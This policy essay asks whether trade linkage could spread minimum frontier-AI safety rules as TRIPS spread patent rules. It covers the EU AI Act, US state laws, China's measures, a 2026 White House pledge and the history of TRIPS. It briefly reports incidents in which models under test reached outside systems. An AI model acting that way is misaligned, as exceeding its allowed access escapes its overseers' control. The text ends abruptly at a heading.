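# Could trade agreements spread minimum AI safety standards the way they spread intellectual property rules?

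## Trade linkage, TRIPS and the AI safety rules that might be spread

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, sets minimum standards for patents, copyright, trademarks and several other forms of intellectual property. Governments concluded it in April 1994 as part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that administers the main global trade agreements. It took effect on 1 January 1995 and binds every WTO member. Before TRIPS, a country could decide whether to grant patents on medicines and for how long, and many granted none. Under TRIPS, a country that wanted secure access to other members' markets had to write the minimum standards into its own law, although poorer countries got extra time.

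Trade linkage makes trade benefits depend on adopting a rule about something other than trade. Governments have linked trade to intellectual property, labour rights and environmental protection. Some people now ask whether trade linkage could also spread safety requirements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build such models, but the harm from a badly tested or badly secured one could cross borders. A government that regulates strictly also has to worry that developers will move elsewhere, or that a less careful foreign rival will get ahead. A minimum standard, which every party must meet but may exceed, would ease that worry if enough countries adopted and followed it.

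### How a trade agreement carries a domestic rule

In trade agreements, governments exchange market access. One government might promise to cap its tariff on shirts in return for another's promise to cap its tariff on cars. Negotiators can also include other promises in the exchange, such as a promise to change domestic law. A government with little interest in patents may still agree to grant them if its textile exporters expect to gain more from open markets than its drug makers expect to lose. In theory, the government will also keep its promise, because breaking it would put the exporters' access at risk and give them a reason to lobby for compliance.

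The WTO links the two sides of the exchange through the single undertaking, under which a government accepts the whole package of WTO agreements or none of it. In the previous round of global trade talks, which ended in 1979, governments could choose which side agreements to sign. The 1994 package removed that choice, except for a few optional agreements on matters such as government procurement, so a country that wanted the tariff cuts also had to accept TRIPS.

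The package also limits discrimination. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give it to like goods from every other member. Under national treatment, a member must treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones once they have crossed the border. TRIPS extends both rules to people and firms, so foreign inventors and authors get at least the protection that a country's own nationals get. Most-favoured-nation treatment would make it hard for a member to offer low tariffs only to countries that have passed an AI safety law. WTO law does allow departures, including for free trade areas and for aims such as health and security.

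Governments enforce the rules through dispute settlement. A government that thinks another has broken a rule first asks for consultations. If 60 days of talks fail, it can demand a panel, usually of three people, which hears both sides and issues a report. The members adopt the report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser cannot block it alone. The loser then has a reasonable period to change its law. If it doesn't, the winner may ask permission to withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value. In December 2019, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing government can now keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

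A country that wins a WTO dispute should first withdraw benefits in the area where the breach occurred. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it may withdraw them in a different area, which is known as cross-retaliation. Suppose country A refuses to grant patents on medicines, and arbitrators value the loss to country B's drug companies at $50 million a year. With WTO permission, B could put a tariff on shirts from A, high enough to cut that trade by $50 million a year, and keep it there until A changes its law. The shirt makers had nothing to do with the patent dispute, which is why the threat can work and also why people object to it. Countries can also retaliate against intellectual property over a dispute about goods. In 2000 WTO arbitrators allowed Ecuador to suspend intellectual property protection for European right holders, up to $201.6 million a year, because the European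 Union had not corrected its banana import rules. Ecuador settled without using the permission.

Governments make the same exchange outside the WTO, in bilateral and regional trade deals. Many of these deals contain TRIPS-plus rules, which are intellectual property duties that go beyond TRIPS. Under Section 301 of its trade law, the United States can also unilaterally impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that it judges to burden US commerce. It threatened such tariffs while pressing other governments to accept TRIPS.

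### What TRIPS requires of governments

TRIPS requires members to make patents available for products and processes in all fields of technology, provided that the invention is new, involves an inventive step and has an industrial use. Protection must last at least 20 years from filing. Much of the effect came from the phrase "all fields of technology", which ended members' freedom to exclude medicines or farm chemicals. Rich countries had to adjust too, though far less. The United States, which had counted 17 years from the grant of a patent, switched to the 20-year term in 1995.

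TRIPS incorporates most of the Berne Convention, an older copyright treaty that protects a work for the author's life plus 50 years. TRIPS adds that computer programs count as literary works. Trademark registrations must last at least seven years at a time, and owners must be able to renew them indefinitely. Members may exceed these minimums but are not required to.

TRIPS added enforcement obligations that earlier intellectual property treaties mostly lacked. Members must give right holders access to civil courts that can order infringers to stop and to pay damages. They must let right holders ask customs officers to hold suspected counterfeit and pirated goods, and they must have criminal penalties for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale. As a concession to governments with small budgets, the agreement does not require members to set up a separate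 court system for intellectual property or to move resources to it from the enforcement of law in general.

TRIPS contains several exceptions. A country may refuse patents on surgical methods, on plants and animals other than microorganisms, and on inventions whose sale it must prevent to protect public order or morality. It may allow limited uses of a patented invention without the owner's permission, such as research. It may also issue a compulsory licence, which is a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, if it meets conditions that include adequate payment to the owner. The conflict over TRIPS later centred on how freely governments could use these exceptions in practice.

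Two features of TRIPS matter for any comparison with AI. First, many of its duties are easy to check, because anyone can read a statute and see whether the patent term is 20 years. Second, each patent, copyright or trademark has an owner with money at stake, who will notice infringement, go to court, and complain to a friendly government if the court does nothing. TRIPS could therefore rely on these private owners for much of its monitoring.

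### What an AI safety floor could contain

An AI safety requirement here means a legal duty on a frontier AI developer, such as risk assessment, testing, security or incident reporting. No treaty sets minimum AI safety requirements the way TRIPS sets minimum intellectual property rules. Such a treaty could draw on domestic laws and voluntary pledges, which differ considerably in whom they cover and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

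The European Union has the most developed binding rules. Its AI Act covers all general-purpose models and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and that affect the EU market through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. In practice, the first test is training compute. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold.

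RGPD's *Article 55* requires a company with such a model to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The company must also assess and mitigate risks from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use, so the duty applies before release. It must report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a duty to notify the Commission that the model exists, on top of the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary that every general-purpose provider owes.

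The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these short clauses into a procedure. Under its safety chapter, signatories write a risk framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and always assess four dangers: offensive cyber capability, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter also sets deadlines for incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The Code is voluntary, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes, but the Act is law, so a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

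These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that a recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The amending law did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

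The AI Office has started to use its powers gently. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. WSGR reports that the Office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers where those fail. It is still difficult to predict how hard the Office will press a large American developer.

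California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is narrower. It came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its fullest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The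 state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York has enacted a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, the bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

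China regulates the same companies' products through its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. These apply to services for the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company keeps for research. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, shows what the assessors look for. It includes a test of questions the model should refuse, with a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent. Most of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so it only partly overlaps with the Western concern about weapons and loss of control. The authorities can order corrections, suspend a service or have a non-compliant foreign service blocked.

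At the federal level, the United States has a pledge that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that the text President Trump published is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI in general.

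*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Joint Commitment's four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they uncover. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, and these prompted the clause about hacking.

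The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal endorsement of self-regulation, with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Two signatories, Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg of Meta, described it as a start. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That objection seems right, and the defect is serious for a minimum standard, because an external audit means little if the company decides what the auditor may examine.

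| Instrument | Whom it covers | Heaviest sanction | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models presumed to qualify above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by designation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign | None of its own | Voluntary |
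| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on the same thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services in mainland China | Suspension or blocking, plus penalties under other laws | In force since 15 August 2023 |
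| Joint Commitment | Six US companies | None | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a European fine of 3 percent would be €600 million, several hundred times what California can seek for one violation. The difference in thresholds matters less for the largest companies, whose leading models are likely to exceed both, than for the next tier of developers. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the full European duties and none of California's.

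Jurisdictions agree more on the duties themselves. The EU, California and New York all require large developers to document an assessment of severe risks from their models, set out measures against those risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to a public authority. These four duties are the obvious candidates for a minimum standard. External audit could be a fifth, since the Joint Commitment calls for it, though SB 53 only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. China shares the idea of testing models before release and filing the results with the state, but agreeing with Beijing on what to test for would take more work.

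Most of these duties are procedural. A developer must have a framework and follow it, but none of the Western instruments sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. This makes a minimum standard easier to agree on but harder to enforce. A trade panel could quickly confirm that a country had passed a law like SB 53, but it would need technical staff and access to confidential information to find out whether the country's regulator could tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one. Safety rules also have no equivalent of the patent owner, because they protect the public at large, often in other countries, and these people will rarely know that a developer skipped a test.

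The United States pressed hardest for TRIPS, but it has no binding federal AI safety rule that other countries could copy. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump opposes legislation. The binding American duties therefore come from states, which do not negotiate trade agreements. The administration does operate a framework for new frontier models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*, regards as effectively a licensing system. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, so other countries could hardly adopt it. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

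The EU already uses conditional market access, which means letting products or services in only if the seller or its country meets a standard. An American or Chinese company that offers a systemic-risk model in Europe must meet the EU's requirements wherever it trained the model. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the signatories of the White House pledge face European fines if they break EU rules there. But these requirements apply only to companies that want European customers, whereas a rule modelled on TRIPS would require each government to pass and enforce its own law, including the many governments that have no frontier developer today and might see nothing to regulate.

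### Whether it would work and whether it would be fair

Trade linkage would be effective if it got the rules adopted and obeyed. Adoption is easier to observe, since a government under trade pressure can pass a law within a year or two. Obedience depends on the capacity gap, the difference between what a rule requires of a government and what its staff, money and institutions can do. Even full obedience would reduce the danger only if the rules required the right things, and methods for testing AI are still changing.

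The legitimacy of the arrangement, meaning its fairness to those who must accept it, is a separate question from whether it would work. Legitimacy depends on who wrote the rules, what a country would lose by refusing them, who pays for compliance, who gains from it, and whether weaker parties can get the rules changed if they turn out badly. A tariff threat could lead a hundred countries to pass safety laws that none of their parliaments wanted. The two or three countries where the frontier developers are might refuse to sign even minimum standards that every government had helped to write and could afford to apply.

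## How intellectual property rules became global

### From patent treaties to trade talks

In the early 1980s, countries could still refuse to patent medicines because the main patent treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, set no rule on which inventions they had to patent. Adrian Otten, who was secretary to the negotiating group, explains this in Watal and Taubman's *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (2015), a WTO collection of essays by participants in the talks.

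The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, administered the Paris Convention, and developing countries held most of the votes there. At a conference that opened in 1980, they tried to loosen the convention, mainly to make it easier to override a patent whose owner did not manufacture locally. Rich countries wanted tighter rules, and the conference ended in 1984 without an agreed text. legalanthology.ch's *The TRIPS Negotiations* traces the move of intellectual property into trade talks to repeated failures like this one.

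WIPO also had no way to penalise a country with weak laws. A government with a complaint could go to the International Court of Justice, but none did. Companies that owned patents and copyrights preferred a trade forum because a developing country that breached a trade agreement could lose some of its exports, often farm goods or raw materials (Abbott 2025, *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*).

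The United States first raised the subject in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, in 1978. It proposed a code for stopping counterfeit trademarked goods at the border. At first only the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, supported the code, but Canada and Japan had joined them by 1982. In 1985 an expert group agreed that counterfeiting was a growing problem but disagreed about whether GATT was the place to deal with it.

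By then American companies wanted far more than border checks. The dollar had almost doubled in value between 1978 and 1985, which hurt US exporters. According to Otten, many Americans thought GATT served industries in which the United States was losing its lead and neglected farming, services and intellectual property, where the country was strong. Film, music, book and software companies formed a joint lobby in 1984. In March 1986 about a dozen large companies, including Pfizer and IBM, set up the Intellectual Property Committee to get the subject into the next round of trade talks. The committee then recruited the main European and Japanese business federations, and in June 1988 the three groups published a joint framework of minimum standards.

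Trade ministers opened that round, the Uruguay Round, at Punta del Este in September 1986. Counterfeit goods were the only intellectual property issue their mandate clearly covered. It also allowed negotiators to "elaborate as appropriate new rules". The US government read this as permission to write worldwide patent standards, but most developing countries did not.

### Section 301, Special 301 and tariff preferences

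While these talks went on, the US government also pressed individual countries. Its main tool was Section 301, which covered "unjustifiable, unreasonable, or discriminatory" practices, according to a proclamation by President Reagan (Reagan Library, 1988). A practice could be "unreasonable" without breaking any treaty, so the US could use the law against countries that had never agreed to patent medicines. A company or trade association could petition for a case, or the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade official, could open one without a petition.

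In 1984 Congress made inadequate protection of intellectual property a ground for action under Section 301, as the drug industry had asked. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association testified in 1987 that it had lobbied Congress in 1984 to add intellectual property both to Section 301 and to the conditions for tariff preferences. Diplomatic cables in *U.S. Department of State cables regarding Brazil and pharmaceutical patents and prices* record this testimony. The campaign group KEI obtained the cables under freedom of information law.

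Tariff preferences let many goods from developing countries enter the United States duty-free. The US government had never promised these preferences in a treaty, so it could withdraw them without breaking a trade rule. In April 1992 it withdrew them from about $60 million of Indian exports, mostly chemicals and medicines, over India's weak patent protection.

Special 301, which Congress added in 1988, made the process annual. The Trade Representative must identify countries that deny adequate protection to intellectual property each year, and must normally open an investigation of the worst offenders within 30 days. The office also keeps a "priority watch list" and a milder "watch list". Being on either list carries no penalty, but it is a warning that one could follow. Taiwan was placed on the priority watch list in May 1989. According to the US International Trade Commission (USITC), it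 moved down to the watch list after taking steps to improve enforcement, and stayed there through 1990.

Sometimes the threat of tariffs was enough. The US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 case against South Korea in November 1985 and closed it in 1986 without imposing tariffs, after Korea agreed to grant patents on medicines and chemicals and to strengthen its copyright law. The United States was then buying more than a third of Korea's exports, so Korea had much to lose from a long dispute.

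### The tariffs on Brazil, 1988 to 1990

Brazil held out longer. It had ended patents on medicines in 1945 and on the processes for making them in 1969. In March 1986 the US embassy asked for talks on patents, price controls, foreign investment and the registration of new drugs. Cables published by KEI show that American companies in Brazil were less eager to press the issue than their head offices were. Sixteen firms put their losses from copying at $402 million over ten years, yet only one counted patents among its main concerns. Several regarded copying as a kind of local tax and feared that a fight over it would turn Brazilian firms against them.

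Brazilian officials argued that rich countries had granted drug patents only once their own industries were strong, and that Brazil was entitled to do the same. They also pointed out that they were not breaking any agreement. But they wanted to avoid a trade case. By April 1987 the government had allowed drug prices to rise at least as fast as inflation and had taken the licensing of new drugs away from an agency the companies disliked. The US ambassador read this as an effort to avoid action under Section 301. Brazil offered only further discussion on patents.

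The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association filed its petition on 11 June 1987. Thirteen months later Reagan ruled Brazil's policy unfair, and the White House promised a list of imports it might target, worth at least $200 million (Reagan Library, 1988). According to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, the association asked for sanctions of $100 million to $150 million, its estimate of its members' yearly losses. On 20 October 1988 Reagan imposed 100 percent duties on a smaller amount of trade, covering certain paper products, drugs and consumer electronics. Raghavan (1988), a journalist who covered the trade talks from Geneva, put the trade affected at about $40 million, and SUNS (1989), a Geneva news service, gave the same figure for a year's imports.

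A Brazilian exporter with a $1 million shipment on the list now faced $1 million in duty, enough to end most sales. The damage to Brazil as a whole was slight. According to the USITC, the United States imported $9.06 billion of Brazilian goods in 1988, so the duties applied to about 0.4 percent of the trade. They lasted 20 months, from the end of October 1988 to 2 July 1990. If they had stopped every sale of the listed products, Brazil would have lost roughly $67 million in sales.

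Brazil protested before the duties took effect. In an August 1988 letter, reproduced in GATT's *United States* (1988), it called the planned restrictions unilateral and discriminatory. *U.S. Actions Against Brazil Protested in GATT* (Raghavan, 1988) reports that a senior Brazilian official had already warned that the restrictions would undermine the whole Uruguay Round, and that eight countries, including India, Egypt and Argentina, gave him some support. GATT members agreed in February 1989 to set up a panel, but it never ruled.

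The next month Carla Hills, the new Trade Representative, told Congress that the duties would stay until Brazil provided patents on medicines, as the Pink Sheet's *Brazil Trade Sanctions Will Not Be Lifted Unless Drug Patents Are Honored* reported. But the United States settled for a promise to seek a patent law, which Fernando Collor, who had become president in March, made on 26 June 1990. Hills lifted the duties within a week. Collor sent a bill to the Brazilian Congress in April 1991, and the United States opened another investigation in 1993. Brazil did not enact the law until 1996, when TRIPS was already in force.

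The American tariffs alone probably did not persuade Brazil to promise a patent law. Collor's predecessor faced them for more than 16 months and conceded nothing on patents. Collor was opening the economy generally. He announced a cut in Brazil's maximum tariff from 105 percent to 40 percent, abolished a long list of banned imports and freed many drug prices. A patent law fitted that programme, and the American tariffs gave him a reason to promise one early. Brazil also had other disputes with the United States to settle, including one over software. The United States threatened tariffs in that dispute in 1987, in response to $105 million in lost sales, according to the Reagan Library (1987).

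The drug association, however, told the 1987 hearing that other developing countries would treat Brazil as a precedent. The United States still uses Section 301, and in July 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced new action under it against Brazil on other grounds.

### How the resistance ended

At the talks in Geneva, India and Brazil led the opposition to worldwide standards. They argued that patent law balanced interests within a country, that it had little to do with trade, and that WIPO was the proper forum. The richer countries were not yet united. The European Communities did not fully back the American position on substantive standards until mid-1988, partly because negotiating on patents in GATT would shift power from their member states to the European institutions. In Watal and Taubman, Thomas Cottier, who led the Swiss team, recalls the early meetings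 as a dialogue of the deaf, in which neither side had solid evidence for its economic claims.

Ministers met in Montreal in December 1988 to review progress in the Uruguay Round. By then Congress had passed Special 301, and Otten writes that developing countries could see that if they kept intellectual property out of the round, they would have to face the United States alone in bilateral talks. They could also see that the round might bring them gains in textiles, farming and tropical products. Some began to shift their positions, especially those with export-led economies. The meeting failed when Latin American farm exporters decided the offer on agriculture was too small, but negotiators completed the midterm deal in April 1989.

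Under the April decision, developing countries agreed to negotiate on everything the United States had asked for: standards of protection, enforcement and dispute settlement. In return, ministers left open whether the results would belong to GATT or to another organisation. They also promised to consider the development aims of national patent systems and to strengthen commitments to settle disputes multilaterally. Japan and most other rich countries wanted that last promise too, because the United States could impose tariffs on them.

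India and Brazil now fought over the content. In the spring of 1990 they and twelve other developing countries submitted their own draft, alongside drafts from the United States, the European Communities, Japan and Switzerland. Lars Anell, the Swedish chairman, had the five texts merged into one and revised it repeatedly. About 25 important issues were still open when ministers met in Brussels in December 1990, and the meeting again collapsed over farming. Otten remembers the Argentine minister bursting into the room to stop the TRIPS negotiators, who were still working.

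The hardest questions concerned medicines. If every country had to grant patents on them, negotiators had to settle when a government could issue a compulsory licence, whether patents would cover drugs already invented, and how long poorer countries could wait to comply. They worked through these questions in small groups, typically of ten developed and ten developing countries, and reported to the other countries. Anell decided the last three points himself, two of them about transition periods. On 20 December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, GATT's director-general, published the result as part of a draft agreement for the whole round.

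Dunkel's draft also placed the rules under a proposed new organisation with a single system for settling disputes. In late 1993 the United States made five requests for changes to the text, including stronger protection for drug test data. Other governments feared that the deal would collapse, and negotiators made only two substantive changes. Ministers signed the package at Marrakesh in April 1994. A country could still refuse to join, but the package replaced the old GATT with a new one, so a country that stayed out would lose its existing trade rights.

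### Why governments accepted

Peter Drahos and John Braithwaite, in *Information Feudalism* (2002), stress coercion. They argue that American trade threats overcame developing countries' resistance and led them to sign rules that served foreign companies. Susan Sell, in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), focuses on the companies and concludes that about a dozen of them in effect made law for the world.

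The record supports much of this. The companies helped to write the American trade law, brought the case against Brazil and drafted standards years before most governments had a position, but they did not get everything they wanted. According to KEI, the drug association's demands on Brazil at the 1987 hearing included longer patents, a reversed burden of proof in infringement cases and an end to compulsory licences. TRIPS lengthened patents and, for some process patents, reversed the burden of proof, but it kept compulsory licences. The penalties the United States imposed were small relative to the trade at stake, so its threats must have worked mainly through fear of further penalties.

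Cottier accepts that lobbying was critical at the start but denies that it explains the outcome. He points to the turn towards markets after the fall of the Berlin Wall, when countries wanted foreign investment and saw patents as one of the conditions for getting it. This may help to explain why developing countries signed in 1994, but not why they agreed to negotiate on standards in April 1989, seven months before the Wall fell.

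A second explanation is that developing countries accepted patent protection in exchange for access to textile and farm markets. The collapses of talks in Montreal and Brussels show how closely governments linked these subjects, and so does the timetable. Rich countries agreed to phase out their textile quotas by 2005, the same year that the longest transition period for drug patents in developing countries would end, and Otten writes that this was no coincidence. But importing countries could keep almost half of their textile trade under quota until the last day, and Cottier judges that the balance between these concessions ultimately failed. Countries that exported neither clothing nor much food gained even less from the agreement.

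Governments also wanted protection from unilateral tariffs, a motive Otten stresses. It would explain why India preferred a common rule to annual arguments with the US Trade Representative. USITC reports that in June 1990 the United States ruled India's restrictions on foreign investment and insurance unreasonable, but imposed no penalties because the Uruguay Round might deal with the restrictions. This explanation is compatible with coercion, since the threat of tariffs is what made governments want protection. The protection was incomplete, because Special 301 survived the creation of the WTO and the United States soon asked for more than TRIPS required.

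Some negotiators may not have fully understood what they were signing. Many were trade officials new to patents, and Otten says that developing countries had fewer experts at home to consult. In the second half of 1989, the GATT secretariat prepared tables comparing each proposal with existing treaties, partly to bring everyone up to the same level of knowledge. India and Brazil knew the subject well and fought for exceptions clause by clause, so ignorance cannot explain their conduct. It is a more plausible explanation for the many smaller countries that were seldom in the room.

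Domestic demand for stronger protection varied by subject. India, which had film and software industries, took a position on computer programs and audiovisual works that was closer to the American one than to Brazil's. Patents had less domestic support. Only 51 of the 10,000 applications Brazil's patent office received in 1985 came from Brazilian firms or individuals, according to a cable published by KEI. Brazilian drug makers thought that patents might destroy them.

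Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the subject. Otten and Cottier helped to make TRIPS and have reason to remember it as a fair exchange, while Drahos, Braithwaite and Sell wrote as its critics. Still, the accounts agree on more than one might expect. American threats made the status quo worse for countries that resisted, which made a common rule attractive. Textiles and farming gave their governments gains to present at home, and by 1994 staying out would have left them worse off than signing. It is hard to believe that India or Brazil would have accepted the same terms on drug patents without the pressure.

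### The ratchet after 1994

TRIPS sets minimum standards, so later trade agreements could raise them but not lower them. The United States and the EU, and later Japan and Switzerland, asked for stricter "TRIPS-plus" rules in bilateral and regional agreements. In 2002 Congress told American negotiators to seek protection similar to that in US law. A country that agreed to stricter rules normally had to give the same protection to companies from every other WTO member, because the most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS has no general exception for free trade agreements.

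Data exclusivity shows how one rule spread. A company that wants approval for a new medicine must give the regulator its trial results. A generic manufacturer usually shows only that its copy is equivalent and otherwise relies on the earlier approval. Data exclusivity forbids that reliance for a fixed number of years, even if no patent covers the drug. A 1984 US law set the period at five years for drugs with a new active ingredient. TRIPS requires members to protect trial data against "unfair commercial use" but sets no period. The United States tried to strengthen the TRIPS rule in 1993 but failed.

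The United States used bilateral trade agreements to obtain stronger intellectual property protections than it had won in Geneva. Its free trade agreement with Chile, in force since January 2004, requires at least five years of exclusivity for medicines and ten for farm chemicals. Chile wrote both periods into its industrial property law in 2005 but added exceptions, including one that denies exclusivity to companies that wait more than a year after their first foreign approval before applying in Chile. American drug companies complained that Chile's protection was inadequate, and in 2007 the US Trade Representative moved Chile up to the priority watch list. Swiss and Japanese companies could also use the new protection, although their governments had given Chile nothing in return.

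Countries can set aside stricter intellectual property rules when the country pushing for them leaves an agreement. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, contained a data exclusivity rule for medicines. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the other eleven suspended that rule and several others on intellectual property before bringing the agreement into force. National laws are harder to undo. Abbott expects TRIPS standards to outlast the WTO's decline because countries have written them into their own laws and into other treaties.

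He also describes the agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025. It obliges Malaysia to protect intellectual property strongly, with criminal penalties and border checks against copyright and trademark infringement. It has no independent panel to settle disputes, and either side can still impose further tariffs under its own law. Malaysia has therefore taken on new duties without the protection from unilateral tariffs that helped persuade countries to accept TRIPS.

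### The conditions that made linkage work

The following conditions appear roughly in order of importance, although nobody can measure their separate effects.

1. The United States had a market that exporters could not easily replace, and it had shown that it would close part of it. The threat worked fastest on Korea, which depended heavily on American buyers.
2. The other large economies came to want broadly the same rules. After mid-1988 a country under American pressure could not expect Europe to oppose them on its behalf.
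3. Refusal became expensive. A government that rejected TRIPS in 1994 would have lost its existing trade rights along with the new ones.
4. Well-organised companies stood to profit. They paid for years of lobbying, supplied draft rules and reported countries that fell short.
5. Reluctant governments could win something they valued, chiefly in textiles and farming, even if some of it came late or disappointed them.
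6. The alternative to a common rule was a series of bilateral disputes with a much stronger country.
7. Negotiators had a century of treaties and national law to copy. They argued about how far to extend patents and copyright, but did not have to invent them.
8. The text gave poorer countries extra time and kept exceptions such as compulsory licences, so governments could sign while still disagreeing about medicines.
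9. Several governments were already opening their economies, and some, like Collor's, could present stronger patents as part of their own reforms.

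## How poorer countries put the rules into practice

A developing country that accepted TRIPS in 1994 still had to write the rules into law and then get officials to apply them. Most governments outside the poorest group passed the laws within about a decade. Enforcement was patchier, because it depended on patent examiners, judges and customs officers whom many of these countries did not have. Evidence that the rules led to more invention or foreign investment is harder to find.

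### Deadlines and extensions

TRIPS originally gave rich countries one year to comply and developing countries five, according to the Commission on Intellectual Property Rights' *Integrating Intellectual Property Rights and Development Policy* (2002), a report by an independent panel that the British government had appointed. A developing country that did not yet grant product patents in a field such as medicines could wait another five years to introduce them. The least-developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest states, had until 2006 and could ask for more time. They asked repeatedly, citing tight budgets, weak administration and the need to build a "sound and viable technological base", a phrase quoted in *Has the TRIPS Waiver Helped the Least Developed Countries Progress Towards Innovation*.

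| Countries and duties | Original deadline | Later deadlines | Deadline now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries, all duties | 1 January 1996 | None | Passed |
| Developing countries, most duties | 1 January 2000 | None | Passed |
| Developing countries, product patents in fields they had excluded | 1 January 2005 | None | Passed |
| Least-developed countries, most duties | 1 January 2006 | 1 July 2013, then 1 July 2021 | 1 July 2034 |
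| Least-developed countries, medicine patents | 1 January 2006 | 1 January 2016 | 1 January 2033 |

A country loses the general extension if it leaves the least-developed category before 2034. When WTO members granted the first general extension in 2005, they barred least-developed countries from using the extra time to weaken laws they already had. This left countries that had legislated early with less freedom than those that had done nothing. The 2013 extension replaced the ban with a softer statement about preserving progress.

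Hamdan-Livramento (2009), in *How compliant are developing countries with their TRIPS obligations?*, scored the laws of 53 developing countries and found that almost all used the transition period they were offered. Some, including Jamaica, missed the 2000 deadline. Income did not reliably explain which countries complied first, but those that had also accepted intellectual property duties in a regional trade agreement tended to comply earlier. The regional agreements may have sped up compliance, though governments that already wanted stronger protection may also have been more willing to sign them.

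### What compliance demanded and what it cost

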